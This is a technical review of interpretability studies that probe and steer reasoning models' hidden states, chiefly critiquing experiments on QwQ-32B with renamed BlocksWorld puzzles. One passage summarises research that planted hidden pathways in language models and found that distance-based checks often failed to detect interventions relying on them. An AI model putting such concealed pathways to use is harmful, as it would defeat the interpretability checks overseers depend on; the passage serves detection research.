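The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, random guessing finds the final answer with probability $1/K$. The next name is never the right answer at these positions, so Han and colleagues use a stricter level of $1/(K-1)$ for it. With five candidates, the levels are 20% and 25%. The emission gap compares the two scores after subtracting their chance levels:

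$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{next}) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

The probe identified the next name with an accuracy of 0.966, against a chance level of 0.234, and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221, against 0.186. The gap is therefore

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

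The paper reports 0.696, presumably from unrounded figures. The hidden state carries the coming name almost perfectly and the final answer hardly at all.

The coming name could already be read with an accuracy of 0.906 at layer 20 of 32, before the last layer, where the model must produce its next token. Accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

To check whether the probe had missed the final answer because it was too weak, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right answer to the hidden states and trained the probe again. Its accuracy was 0.221 without the vector, 0.249 with the vector at about a thirtieth of full strength, 0.317 at a tenth, and 0.975 at full strength. The probe would therefore have detected even a faint signal of this kind, but the model could still encode the final answer in some other form.

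Even the small excess of 0.035 may not be a trace of the final answer. At these positions, the next name is always wrong, so a probe can use it to rule out one candidate. With five candidates, that raises the expected accuracy for the final answer from 20% to 25%, although the hidden state contains nothing about which of the other four is right. The highest accuracy this shortcut can be expected to give equals the chance level for the next name:

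| Model and positions | Next name | Final answer | Chance for the final answer | Ruling out the next name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before the answer appears | 0.966 | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, all puzzles with a wrong name | 0.776 | 0.232 | 0.187 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before the answer appears | 0.867 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all puzzles with a wrong name | 0.777 | 0.244 | 0.203 | 0.261 |

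In all four rows, the final-answer accuracy is above ordinary chance and just below what the shortcut allows. Han and colleagues treat the second row as evidence that the final answer is weakly readable, but the coming name could account for all of the accuracy above chance.

They also probed for the final answer in the tokens around its first appearance in the model's conclusion. The probe's accuracy was at chance (0.182) sixteen tokens before the answer, rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Researchers who measured only the last token before the answer could easily mistake this peak for the moment when the model decided.

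### When the final answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their probe now took the whole trace up to a given position as input, and they used every position where the next option letter in the text differed from the model's final answer. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points for the next letter and by 63 for the final answer.

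That difference exaggerates how much better the model represents the final answer. The final letter is an easier target for the probe because it stays the same throughout a trace, while the next letter keeps changing. But the early signal is substantial. Among questions with positions both before and after the first mention of the final letter, the probe identified that letter with 73% accuracy at the earlier positions. Ruling out one of the four options and guessing among the rest would give 33%.

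On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12% of the time, so its predictions did not come simply from solving the questions.

The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so any of these differences could explain the reversal. In a later, exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B, the model with the large emission gap, also had the more readable final answer on MMLU. That points towards the task or the probe rather than the model. One plausible reason is that a model can recall the answer to a factual question immediately but has to derive the answer to an artificial puzzle. When Han and colleagues tried the new probe on DecisionDepth, it failed to learn the next name reliably. They rightly don't treat this failure as evidence that the information is missing, since a simpler probe had already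 found it.

Their interventions are also inconclusive. In the first, they steered the hidden states towards another candidate. To check that the method worked, they applied it at the point where the model gives its answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from this intervention.

In the second experiment, they replaced the hidden state before one name with the state from before another name in the same text. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This suggests that the coming name and the final answer are largely separate, but the result is exploratory. Han and colleagues point out that a complete hidden state from just before a name must contain what the later layers need to produce it, so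 the change in name is almost guaranteed.

### The token before "attack"

Kharlapenko and colleagues include the token before an action's name in each in-naming vector. In naming 1, where "attack" means picking up a block, the hidden state at that token may represent the choice to pick up a block, or only the coming word "attack", or just its first piece, "att". A probe trained only on naming 1 can't distinguish these possibilities because the word and the action always occur together.

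The coming word is less of a problem for comparisons between namings. It is "attack" in one naming and "illuminate" in another, so signals for these words should make the two vectors less alike. The coming word by itself therefore can't explain why the vectors converge, and if anything it makes the measured convergence smaller.

Testing a probe on namings left out of its training is a good safeguard against it detecting words instead of actions, because a probe that has learned to detect "att" is useless when the coming word is "illuminate". Words reused across namings allow a stricter test. For example, "harvest" means picking up in naming 8 and putting down in naming 10, so a probe that tracks the action should give different readings before the word in the two namings, while one that tracks the word should give the same reading. However, QwQ-32B almost always failed in naming 10, so it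 may not have worked out the action there.

Han and colleagues' two-target test would also suit reasoning traces, because they contain many moves that the model considers and then drops. For example, the model may be about to write "attack A" even though its final plan starts with "attack B". One probe could predict the next move the model mentions, and another could predict the move the final plan makes from the same state of the puzzle. If only the first probe succeeds, the hidden state encodes the upcoming words but has no sign of the plan that the second probe can read.

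The targets in this test should be complete moves, including the blocks, because with an empty hand the only legal actions are "attack" and "feast". If the model is about to mention "feast" and the final plan uses "attack", a probe that detects only the coming word can get the planned one right by choosing the other action. It would then score perfectly on both targets without detecting the plan. With three to five possible moves, ruling out the coming one still helps, but much less.

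### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Patching a hidden state into another run shows what the model does with it, which a probe can't. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about films. For each question:

1. The model reasons step by step, and the researchers store its hidden state at every token of the reasoning.
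2. They give the model the same question with an instruction to state only the answer.
3. At one late layer, they replace the hidden state at the last token of this second prompt with one of the stored states.
4. The model continues from there, and they check whether its answer is correct.

They repeated steps 3 and 4 for every stored state. On average, 17% of the states led Llama to the correct answer and 28% led Qwen to it. A successful state could contain the answer. But at layer 29 of 32, it may mostly carry the next word of the original text, which may happen to be the correct option. It may also carry the start of a calculation, which would lead the model to reason briefly despite the instruction. Early states succeeded more often, which is odd if success requires a finished answer but makes sense if these states restart the reasoning.

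For each question, the researchers then averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones. They turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. The table gives accuracy averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
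| Direct answer, with the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

With a direction built for each question, both models did better than with full reasoning and wrote only about 19 tokens, roughly a tenth as many. But building the direction requires the correct answer, because the researchers use it to decide which states count as successful. The model therefore couldn't reach the 85% on a new question by itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge this, and their first attempt to predict the direction from the prompt brought no improvement.

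On a multiple-choice question, the direction may contain little more than the letter of the correct answer. If that letter is C, the successful states are those that make the model answer C, and their average might be a vector for writing "C". This would also explain why the average over a task doesn't help, since it mixes vectors for different letters. Averaging separately over questions with the same correct letter would test this. If those averages work nearly as well as each question's own direction, the directions contain the letter rather than a solution.

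On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Llama wrote about 39 tokens with the directions. In one example, it wrote out the sum that produces the answer. An answer letter can't explain these results, and the direction here seems to prompt a short calculation rather than supply a finished number.

BlocksWorld would be a stricter test because a plan has several moves. One could take a hidden state from late in QwQ-32B's reasoning and patch it into a run that must give the plan immediately. If the state encoded only the next word, that could explain a correct first move but probably not a correct six-move plan. Counting only the runs that start with the plan would exclude those in which the model reasons again first.

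### Finding the step where a trace fails

Reading hidden states might also identify the step where an attempt goes wrong, before the final answer reveals the mistake. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They let the model continue several times from various points in an unsuccessful trace and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They define the failing step as the first one after which this success rate stays at 10% or below, whether or not the step looks valid.

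| Trace up to step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of new continuations | 50% | 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

In this invented example, the failing step is 8. The rate also drops to zero at step 2, but the model recovers afterwards.

The baseline for this task doesn't use any hidden states. It always predicts a step at a fixed fraction $f$ of the trace:

$$\hat{t} = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

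$L$ is the number of steps. With $f = 0.75$ and 21 steps, the rule predicts step 15. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step. The rule works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to locate the failing step from the hidden states of a whole trace, using the 4-billion-parameter model. In ten training runs, no probe beat the length rule on 2,289 traces from new problems. Averaging the predictions of five probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information beyond length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they tested only a probe that estimates the success rate at each point, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

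The data may partly explain the failure. The success rates are rough estimates because they rest on only 4 to 16 continuations from each point, and the failing steps derived from them are equally rough. For about half of the traces, the state the researchers stored for the last step came from an earlier step. A better probe with better labels could still succeed.

A probe's training labels also affect what it seems to find in the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues compared traces that had passed a failing step with wrong traces from which the model could still recover. A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct tended to give more confident scores to the unrecoverable traces. Another probe, trained mainly on the success rates of continuations, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The probes differed in other ways too, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still,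 both orderings can be read from the same layers, and neither can be treated as the model's own assessment.

Position in the trace is probably just as informative in the renamed puzzles. QwQ-32B tries moves before it builds plans, so a probe that predicts whether a move will survive into the final plan could do well just by detecting how far the trace has progressed. The probe should therefore have to outperform a baseline that uses only the timestamp, or the timestamp and the trace's length if the probe is applied to a finished trace.

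## Testing the vectors by changing activations

QwQ-32B's vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" could become more alike without the model using what they have in common. To test whether it does, Kharlapenko and colleagues changed the hidden states at the words for actions and predicates and counted how many puzzles the model then solved. They did this in three ways:

| | Positive steering | Symbolic patching | Negative steering |
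|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the hidden state | Mix in a vector from token 7,000 | Replace it with a vector built from the cross-naming average | Subtract the in-naming vector from token 4,000 |
| Tokens | 1,500–2,500 | 2,000–4,000 | 2,000–4,000 |
| Layers | One of 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 | All layers up to a chosen one | 10 to 20, or 10 to 30 |
| Control | Random vectors | Shuffled vectors | Shuffled vectors |

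Shuffled vectors are the same vectors assigned to the wrong words. For example, mentions of picking up might get the vector for stacking.

### Mixing late vectors into early tokens

For positive steering, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the first 2,500 tokens of 100 held-out traces per naming. They changed the hidden states at each mention of an action or predicate in the last 1,000 of these tokens, then let the model continue. The existing text stays the same, so the change can affect only what the model writes next, when later tokens attend to the altered states.

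The change has two steps. The first mixes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with the vector $\mathbf{v}_a$ for the action, and the second restores the original length:

$$\mathbf{h}' = s\,\mathbf{h} + (1-s)\,\mathbf{v}_a, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}'\,\frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}'\|}$$

The scale $s$ was 2/3, but this doesn't mean that a third of the new state comes from the vector. How far the state turns depends on the relative lengths of the vector and the hidden state. Take a hidden state of (12, 0) and three vectors at right angles to it:

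| Vector | After mixing | After restoring the length | Turned by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (8, 1) | (11.9, 1.5) | 7° |
| (0, 12) | (8, 4) | (10.7, 5.4) | 27° |
| (0, 48) | (8, 16) | (5.4, 10.7) | 63° |

Steering at the same scale can therefore change the hidden state slightly at one layer and almost replace it at another. Centred vectors are probably much shorter than the hidden states, because centring removes the large component that all actions share. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report the lengths, so we can't tell how strong the steering was at any layer.

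Differences in length also complicate the comparison with random vectors, which were as long as the in-naming vectors. Cross-naming vectors are shorter because averaging cancels part of what goes into them. If centred vectors of length 1 from 14 namings have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, their average has length 0.59. The random vectors would then be 1.7 times as long as the cross-naming vectors and would disturb the model more. A cross-naming vector could therefore outperform a random one partly because it disturbs the model less. Random vectors of the same length as the cross-naming vectors would rule this out.

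Kharlapenko and colleagues chose the scale of 2/3 after a trial run with in-naming vectors at layer 20. A scale of 4/5 gave a slightly larger gain, but the effect of 2/3 was more stable across namings. If the trial used the same puzzles as the main experiment, the results at layer 20 will look slightly too good.

### What the gains amount to

The main results are averages over 14 namings with about 100 puzzles each. The last column converts each average into the net number of extra puzzles solved, assuming exactly 100 per naming.

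| Layer | Vectors | Mean gain (points) | Standard error | One-tailed p | Extra puzzles out of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | In-naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | .042 | 22 |
| 20 | Cross-naming | 1.79 | 0.97 | .044 | 25 |
| 20 | Random | −0.36 | 1.08 | .627 | −5 |
| 30 | In-naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | .313 | 9 |
| 30 | Cross-naming | 1.36 | 1.20 | .139 | 19 |
| 40 | In-naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | .274 | 8 |
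| 40 | Cross-naming | 1.43 | 0.64 | .021 | 20 |
| 50 | In-naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | .365 | 5 |
| 50 | Cross-naming | 0.93 | 0.61 | .075 | 13 |

Three of the eight tests of extracted vectors have p-values below .05, with gains of 1.4 to 1.8 points. These tests are one-tailed, so they can detect only gains. Two-tailed tests, which can also detect losses, would double the p-values, and only the result for the cross-naming vectors at layer 40 would stay below .05.

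Running eight tests also makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05/8 = .00625, and none of the results comes close to that.

The correction is strict, however. If the vectors did nothing and the tests were independent, three or more of the eight p-values would fall below .05 less than 1% of the time. But the tests aren't independent, because they use the same puzzles and compare against the same unsteered runs. If the unsteered model happened to solve unusually few puzzles, all eight gains would be too high. The random vectors at layer 20 are some evidence against this, since they did slightly worse than those unsteered runs.

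A better test would compare the extracted vectors directly with the random ones. At layer 20, the model solved 30 more puzzles with the cross-naming vectors than with the random vectors, a difference of about 2.1 percentage points. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare each condition only with the unsteered model, so the uncertainty of this difference is unknown.

The paper describes the cross-naming vectors as more effective than the in-naming vectors, and they did have higher averages at all four layers. But the lead is three puzzles out of 1,400 at layer 20 and 8 to 12 at the other layers, which is weak evidence that an abstract vector works better than one tied to a vocabulary. The cross-naming average also seems to include the naming being steered, so this isn't a clean test of transfer.

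Random variation is probably considerable. The model always generated its most probable next token, but Kharlapenko and colleagues note that their software introduces some numerical instability in long traces. A tiny difference can change one word and, as a result, the 15,000 tokens that follow. Running the unsteered model several times on each puzzle would show how many of the 1,400 results change by chance.

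### The mean and the maximum

The paper also reports much larger gains, up to 11 points in naming 1, where accuracy rose from 33% to 44%. These gains are from the best of layers 20, 30, 40 and 50 for each naming. Choosing the best layer inflates the gains by chance, so they aren't comparable with the means at a fixed layer.

The published standard errors give an idea of how much luck there might be. Multiplying them by $\sqrt{14}$ shows that the gains from cross-naming vectors typically vary between namings by about 3.2 points at a given layer. Suppose that the true gain is 1.4 points for every naming and layer, and the rest of the variation is chance. The best of four independent results would then average

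$$1.4 + 1.03 \times 3.2 \approx 4.7$$

The published maxima average 4.0. The expected average should be somewhat lower than 4.7 because results at different layers are related, so a small uniform gain plus chance variation could explain the maxima.

Naming 1 may still be a real exception. It gained 10 points with its own vectors and 11 with the cross-naming vectors, but both gains are measured against the same unsteered run, so they aren't independent evidence.

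### Random and shuffled vectors that also help

At layer 10 and below, random vectors improved accuracy too. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the disturbance reduces the influence of the words' everyday meanings, which would otherwise lead to errors. This explanation fits the large effect that vocabulary has on accuracy. Random vectors don't usually improve accuracy, however. In a similar control in *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), reasoning vectors taken from a language model improved a model that also processes images, while random vectors of the same length did not.

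The explanation could be tested on naming 20, which uses invented words such as "flixate". These words have no everyday meaning to disrupt, so random vectors shouldn't help there. If they do, something else must cause the improvement. Either way, a gain in the early layers is weak evidence about the content of an extracted vector.

Shuffled vectors had a more puzzling effect. In an exploratory run on fewer layers and namings, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave each action the in-naming vector of a different action, keeping the same swaps throughout each naming. The shuffled vectors helped up to about layer 5, then did harm until about layer 20. From layer 30 they helped again, about as much as the correct vectors did.

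Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that even the wrong action's vector can be useful in late layers because the vectors for different actions share a structural component. This is hard to accept unless the researchers centred actions and predicates together, because four action vectors centred on their own sum to zero and so can't all have a component in the same direction. The late gains might instead come from chance, or from late layers responding to any vector of roughly the right kind.

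The second possibility has a precedent. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen and a Llama model on simple language tasks. They measured effects relative to the effect of patching in the correct hidden states at the chosen layer and all later ones. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs from the present to the past tense had an effect of 0.54, but an equally long vector for another task had an effect of more than 0.6, and a random one 0.18. Comparing the tense vector only with a random one would have wrongly suggested that its effect was specific to its task. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked.

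This makes layer 20 more informative than layer 40 for the puzzle. At layer 20, the correct vectors seem to help and random ones don't, and shuffled ones do harm at about that depth. The cross-naming vectors have their lowest p-value at layer 40, but nobody has reported how shuffled versions do at that layer, so the gain may not depend on matching each vector to its action.

### Replacing the hidden states

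Symbolic patching removes the original hidden state completely. In its place, Kharlapenko and colleagues put

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{symbolic}}[a] = \bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{mean}} + s\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}_a$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{r}}_a$ is the centred cross-naming vector for action $a$ and $s$ is 10 or 20. The paper defines $\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{mean}}$ as the mean of these vectors over all actions, with a separate mean for the predicates. Taken literally, this term is zero, since centred vectors sum to zero. The mean of the uncentred vectors was probably intended. It would supply the large component that all actions share, and Kharlapenko and colleagues say that they wanted the new states to look as natural as possible.

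The scale is hard to judge for the same reason as before. Suppose the shared component is (10, 0) and the cross-naming vector for picking up is (0, 1). The average state for picking up is (10, 1), but the patched state is (10, 10) or (10, 20). This exaggerates the action, but it may also bring the vector closer to the usual length of a hidden state, because averaging removes much of what real states contain.

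The model still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when every action received the same vector, so it evidently doesn't need the hidden states at these mentions to distinguish the actions. It can still attend to the prompt, which contains all the rules, and to the first 2,000 tokens of the trace, because both lie outside the patched window. According to the paper's abstract, symbolic vectors can replace many of the original ones with little loss. But if using a single vector for all actions also causes little loss, that result isn't evidence that the symbolic vectors contain the information the model needs.

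Kharlapenko and colleagues recognised this problem and compared correct symbolic vectors with shuffled ones instead. The correct ones did consistently better at both scales, though the paper presents this only as a plot. The comparison shows that it matters which vector stands at which word, but the difference could arise in two ways, as these invented accuracies illustrate:

| | Correct vectors | One vector for all actions | Shuffled vectors |
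|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vectors help | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| Shuffled vectors mislead | 30% | 30% | 26% |

In both rows, the model is sensitive to the information that distinguishes the actions, but the vectors supply something the model would otherwise lack in the first row only. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran all three conditions, so publishing the accuracy with a single vector might be enough to distinguish these cases.

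### Subtracting the vectors

If the model relies on these vectors, removing them should lower its accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't print a formula for negative steering, but subtracting a vector at some strength $\beta$ has the general form

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \beta\,\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a$$

with $\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a$ the centred in-naming vector from token 4,000. They chose that timestamp because the vectors have nearly converged by then and it falls at the end of the window. Random vectors disturbed the model too little to serve as a control, so they used shuffled ones.

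Subtracting the correct vectors in layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.3 ± 0.99 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. Extending the subtraction to layer 30 increased the difference to 2.9 ± 1.06 points. If these margins are standard errors over the 14 namings, the larger difference has a two-tailed p-value of about .02, which stays below .05 when doubled to correct for picking the better of two results. By this measure, it is stronger evidence than any of the gains from positive steering.

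The shuffled control isn't neutral, however. For any action, the other three centred vectors sum to $-\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a$, so their average is $-\frac{1}{3}\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_a$. Subtracting one of them at random therefore adds a third of the correct vector on average:

| What is subtracted from "attack" | Average effect on the picking-up component |
|---|---|
| The vector for picking up | −1 |
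| The vector for one of the other three actions | +⅓ |

Some of the 2.9 points could then come from the control slightly reinforcing the right action, rather than from the loss of the vector. The control also adds components that belong to other actions, which presumably lowers accuracy. Reporting accuracy without steering alongside both conditions would show which effect is larger.

### The case for a causal role

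Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude from the whole set of experiments that the changes in the vectors during reasoning help the model solve the puzzles and don't merely accompany its progress. Adding late vectors raises accuracy, and subtracting them lowers it. When vectors replace the original states, matching each vector to its action matters. In-naming vectors also start to help at about layer 20, where the actions first separate in the PCA plots.

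Combining several kinds of intervention is sensible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the theory of deep learning, describes evidence for a mechanism as strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation (removing a component) destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The puzzle experiments include a version of each test, but the effects are small and each has its own alternative explanation. Because the effects all point in the same direction, it is more likely that the model uses the vectors at least a little. They provide much less evidence about how much of the model's success depends on the vectors.

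The vectors may be important even if intervening with them has a small effect, because the interventions are crude. They apply one fixed vector to every mention, whether the model is proposing a move or rejecting it. They cover 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of a trace that may run to 20,000, and the model can work out the roles again afterwards. A vector from token 7,000 may also work poorly at token 2,000, since a direction's effect can change over a long context.

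Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They studied one model and one kind of puzzle in detail, kept the interventions simple because the traces are long, and couldn't run an extensive search over settings. They describe the late gains from shuffled vectors as unexplained and the effects as moderate. They expect similar results in other planning puzzles with a fixed set of actions, such as the Towers of Hanoi, but haven't tested this. They also tried steering the base model on QwQ-32B's traces, but saw no noticeable improvement because the base model broke down in such long texts.

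### Right answers from unnatural hidden states

A successful intervention shows that changing a hidden state changes the output. Concluding that the model normally works this way requires assuming that the altered state resembles one the model could have reached by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common methods, including adding the difference between two averages, often break this assumption. The deviation can be harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also activate a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and produce the expected answer through a route the model otherwise never uses.

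They demonstrate this with a tiny network that distinguishes two classes, A and B. Each class has two possible hidden states, and each state has four entries, which feed into three units. A unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network classifies the state as A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (½, ½, 0, −½), and adding this vector to a B state should turn that state into an A.

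| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The change works in both cases. In the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which never responds to a real state of either class. In the second, it comes from unit 1, which also responds to one of the real A states. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude in both cases that the vector had found the network's normal way of recognising A, but this is true only in the second.

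The vectors in the puzzle are also differences between averages, so they carry the same risk. Positive steering restores the length of the hidden state, which prevents one kind of unnatural state but not others. All the altered states in this example have unusual combinations of entries. Symbolic patching probably moves the states further from normal, since it gives every mention of an action the same hidden state, which never happens in a real trace.

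*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether the problem can be detected by measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so the models behaved as before. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which interventions had depended on them.

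In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway were typically closer to natural states than those that worked through the model's real mechanism. Two distance measures therefore did worse than chance at telling them apart, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, whereas the model's real mechanism often needs a larger one.

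Their own test forces the units in the layers after the intervention back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when the planted pathway pushed single units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

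The results are more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including patching and adding mean differences, relied on units outside their normal range. The test would have caught most pathways that rely on such units, but almost none that rely on unusual combinations of units. Directions optimised to produce the desired answer were the riskiest. On the "he" or "she" task, when a planted pathway was visible in single units, 81–100% of their successes went through it. Kharlapenko and colleagues' vectors are plain averages, which should lower the risk. But Liu and Chen changed only one position in a short prompt, and nobody has run their test on an intervention that covers thousands of tokens.

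Shih and colleagues also found signs that effective steering can be unnatural. Their vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change between a wrong and a right run in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect when shortened to the natural length, and neither did patching the model's real hidden state for the correct task into the same single layer. The vectors evidently changed the answer without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer. Publishing the lengths of the vectors and hidden states in QwQ-32B would show whether steering at scale 2/3 has the same problem.

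### Finding out what a vector controls

Even a natural-looking change can work for an unintended reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. When "expected" was option C, adding a vector for it made the model favour C, as intended. They then kept the vector and moved "expected" to another letter. In all five rearrangements, the vector had a larger effect on C than on "expected", and in two of them its effect on "expected" was negative. On questions about the morality of actions, the meaning mattered more than the letter. A gain in one format therefore can't show whether a vector controls the answer's letter or its meaning.

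Using many namings partly protects the puzzle experiments against this error. A cross-naming vector that helps with both "attack" and "illuminate" can't work just by promoting a particular word. But the sentence patterns and the alternation between taking and releasing blocks stay the same in every naming. A vector that contains only these regularities could also help the model write legal moves, and would do better than a shuffled one.

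Shih and colleagues ran a more demanding test in the part of their study that had positive results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the hidden state at one written state, without changing the text. After the next move, the model continued from the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they kept the change but used a different next move, the model's answer changed accordingly. The model was therefore computing with the altered state, not just being pushed towards a certain answer.

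The same idea would work for "attack". Picking up a block makes "pain" true and "province" false, and putting it down does the reverse. One could take a single mention of "attack", exchange the centred vector for picking up for the one for putting down, and ask the model about the effects of the move:

| Question | No change | The vector only promotes "province" | The model treats the move as putting down |
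|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes true? | pain | province | province |
| What becomes false? | province | province | pain |

The vectors should come from other namings, because otherwise the model could recognise "succumb" in the new vector and look up its rule in the prompt. Each trial would need only a few tokens of output instead of a 16,000-token trace, so it would be practical to run thousands of them, and an effect of two or three points would be easy to tell from chance. The trials would also directly test the disputed part of the claim, that the vectors represent what an action does to the blocks.
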